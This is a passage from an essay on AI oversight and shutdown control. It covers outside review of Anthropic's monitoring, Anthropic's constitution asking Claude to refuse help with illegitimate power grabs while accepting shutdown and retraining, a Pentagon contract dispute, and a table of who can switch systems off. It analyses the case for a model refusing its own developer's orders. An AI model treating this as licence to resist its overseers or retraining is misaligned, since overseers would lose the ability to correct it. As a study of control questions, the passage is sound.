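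METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review can therefore correct a company's account of itself, but only as far as the company gives reviewers access. Even a reviewer who saw everything Anthropic has would face the limits of interpretability research.

### Obeying whoever holds the switch

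Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. But the authorised person is also an insider, with the same risks. The more reliably a model obeys, the more its behaviour depends on whoever gives the orders, so a model that did whatever its controller wanted would be safe with a good controller but very dangerous with a bad one.

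According to Anthropic's constitution, people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI did their work and always obeyed, that check would disappear. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks.

The constitution can combine refusal with acceptance of shutdown because the power to stop a model is less dangerous than the power to make it obey every order. Suppose a corrupt official controls a model that drafts arrest warrants. If it obeys every order, he can use it to arrest his opponents. If it obeys only orders to stop, he can prevent it from drafting legitimate warrants, but he can't make it draft illegitimate ones.

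Stopping a model can also do harm if a hospital or an army depends on it. The person who controls the switch may have other powers over the model too. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining, so a company whose model refused an order could, in principle, train the next version to comply. The refusal would delay the order and perhaps attract attention, but people would still have to stop it from being carried out.

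They could do it through courts, regulators, employees who speak out, or rules that stop anyone from retraining a model alone. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to keep its official channels from misusing Claude. Outsiders would need a way to check those mechanisms too.

### Who has the switch?

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over who controls a model. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. NSPM-11 followed in June and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical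 systems without federal approval.

A government has a good reason to want this, because a commander whose supplier could turn off her equipment during a battle would depend on the supplier's goodwill, much as Pettit's slave depends on his master's. But the supplier may be the first to discover that a model is unsafe, and it would then have to persuade officials before it could act. The memorandum moves the final decision about shutting down from the supplier to the government. It does not give the soldiers who use the system, or the civilians near its targets, any power to shut it down.

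Civilian users are often in a similar position. The table shows what various people usually have.

| | A say in the adoption decision | Shut-down control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who pays for her own chatbot | Over her own use | Over her own conversations |
| An employee whose firm chose the chatbot | Seldom | Over her own conversations |
| A loan applicant whom a bank's AI assesses | None | None |
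| The bank | Over its own use | Over its own use |
| The company that runs the model | Yes | Over every copy on its servers |

(If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't shut down the copies, and each person who runs one has their own switch.)

People pass the 2014 test if they belong to a procedure that chose the system and could reverse the choice. A woman who pays for her own chatbot passes for her own use, because she can cancel her subscription. Her colleague, whose employer chose the same chatbot, can close the window but may have to open it again tomorrow to do her job. Like Carl, who has a switch on his wall, she can stop the system but has no say in choosing it. The loan applicant is worse off than either woman. Article 14 gives its five abilities to the people the bank assigns to oversee the system, so even when the article applies, she will depend on the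 loan officer to use them.

Hardly any users pass the test for the model itself. The company decides what values to train into it, when to release it and when to withdraw it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, and many users protested. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it in February 2026. The users had some influence through their complaints, but they had no vote in the decision.

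Citizens have a small say through their legislatures. States have more power in the UN talks, where any one of them can block a consensus. This protects each state from rules it dislikes but makes it hard for the others to change anything, as the review conference showed. Similarly, a department that needed all thirty members to agree before removing its lights would have much less control over the lights than one that decided by majority.

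Suppose the department votes to use a chatbot to answer students' questions and, as with the corridor lights, can vote to drop it. The lights' sensor still follows the rule the staff voted for, but the developer can replace the model behind the chatbot between meetings. By the second meeting, the staff may have a system they never chose. They could borrow a rule from Directive 3000.09 and require a new vote whenever the model changes substantially, as long as the developer agrees to tell them about such changes.
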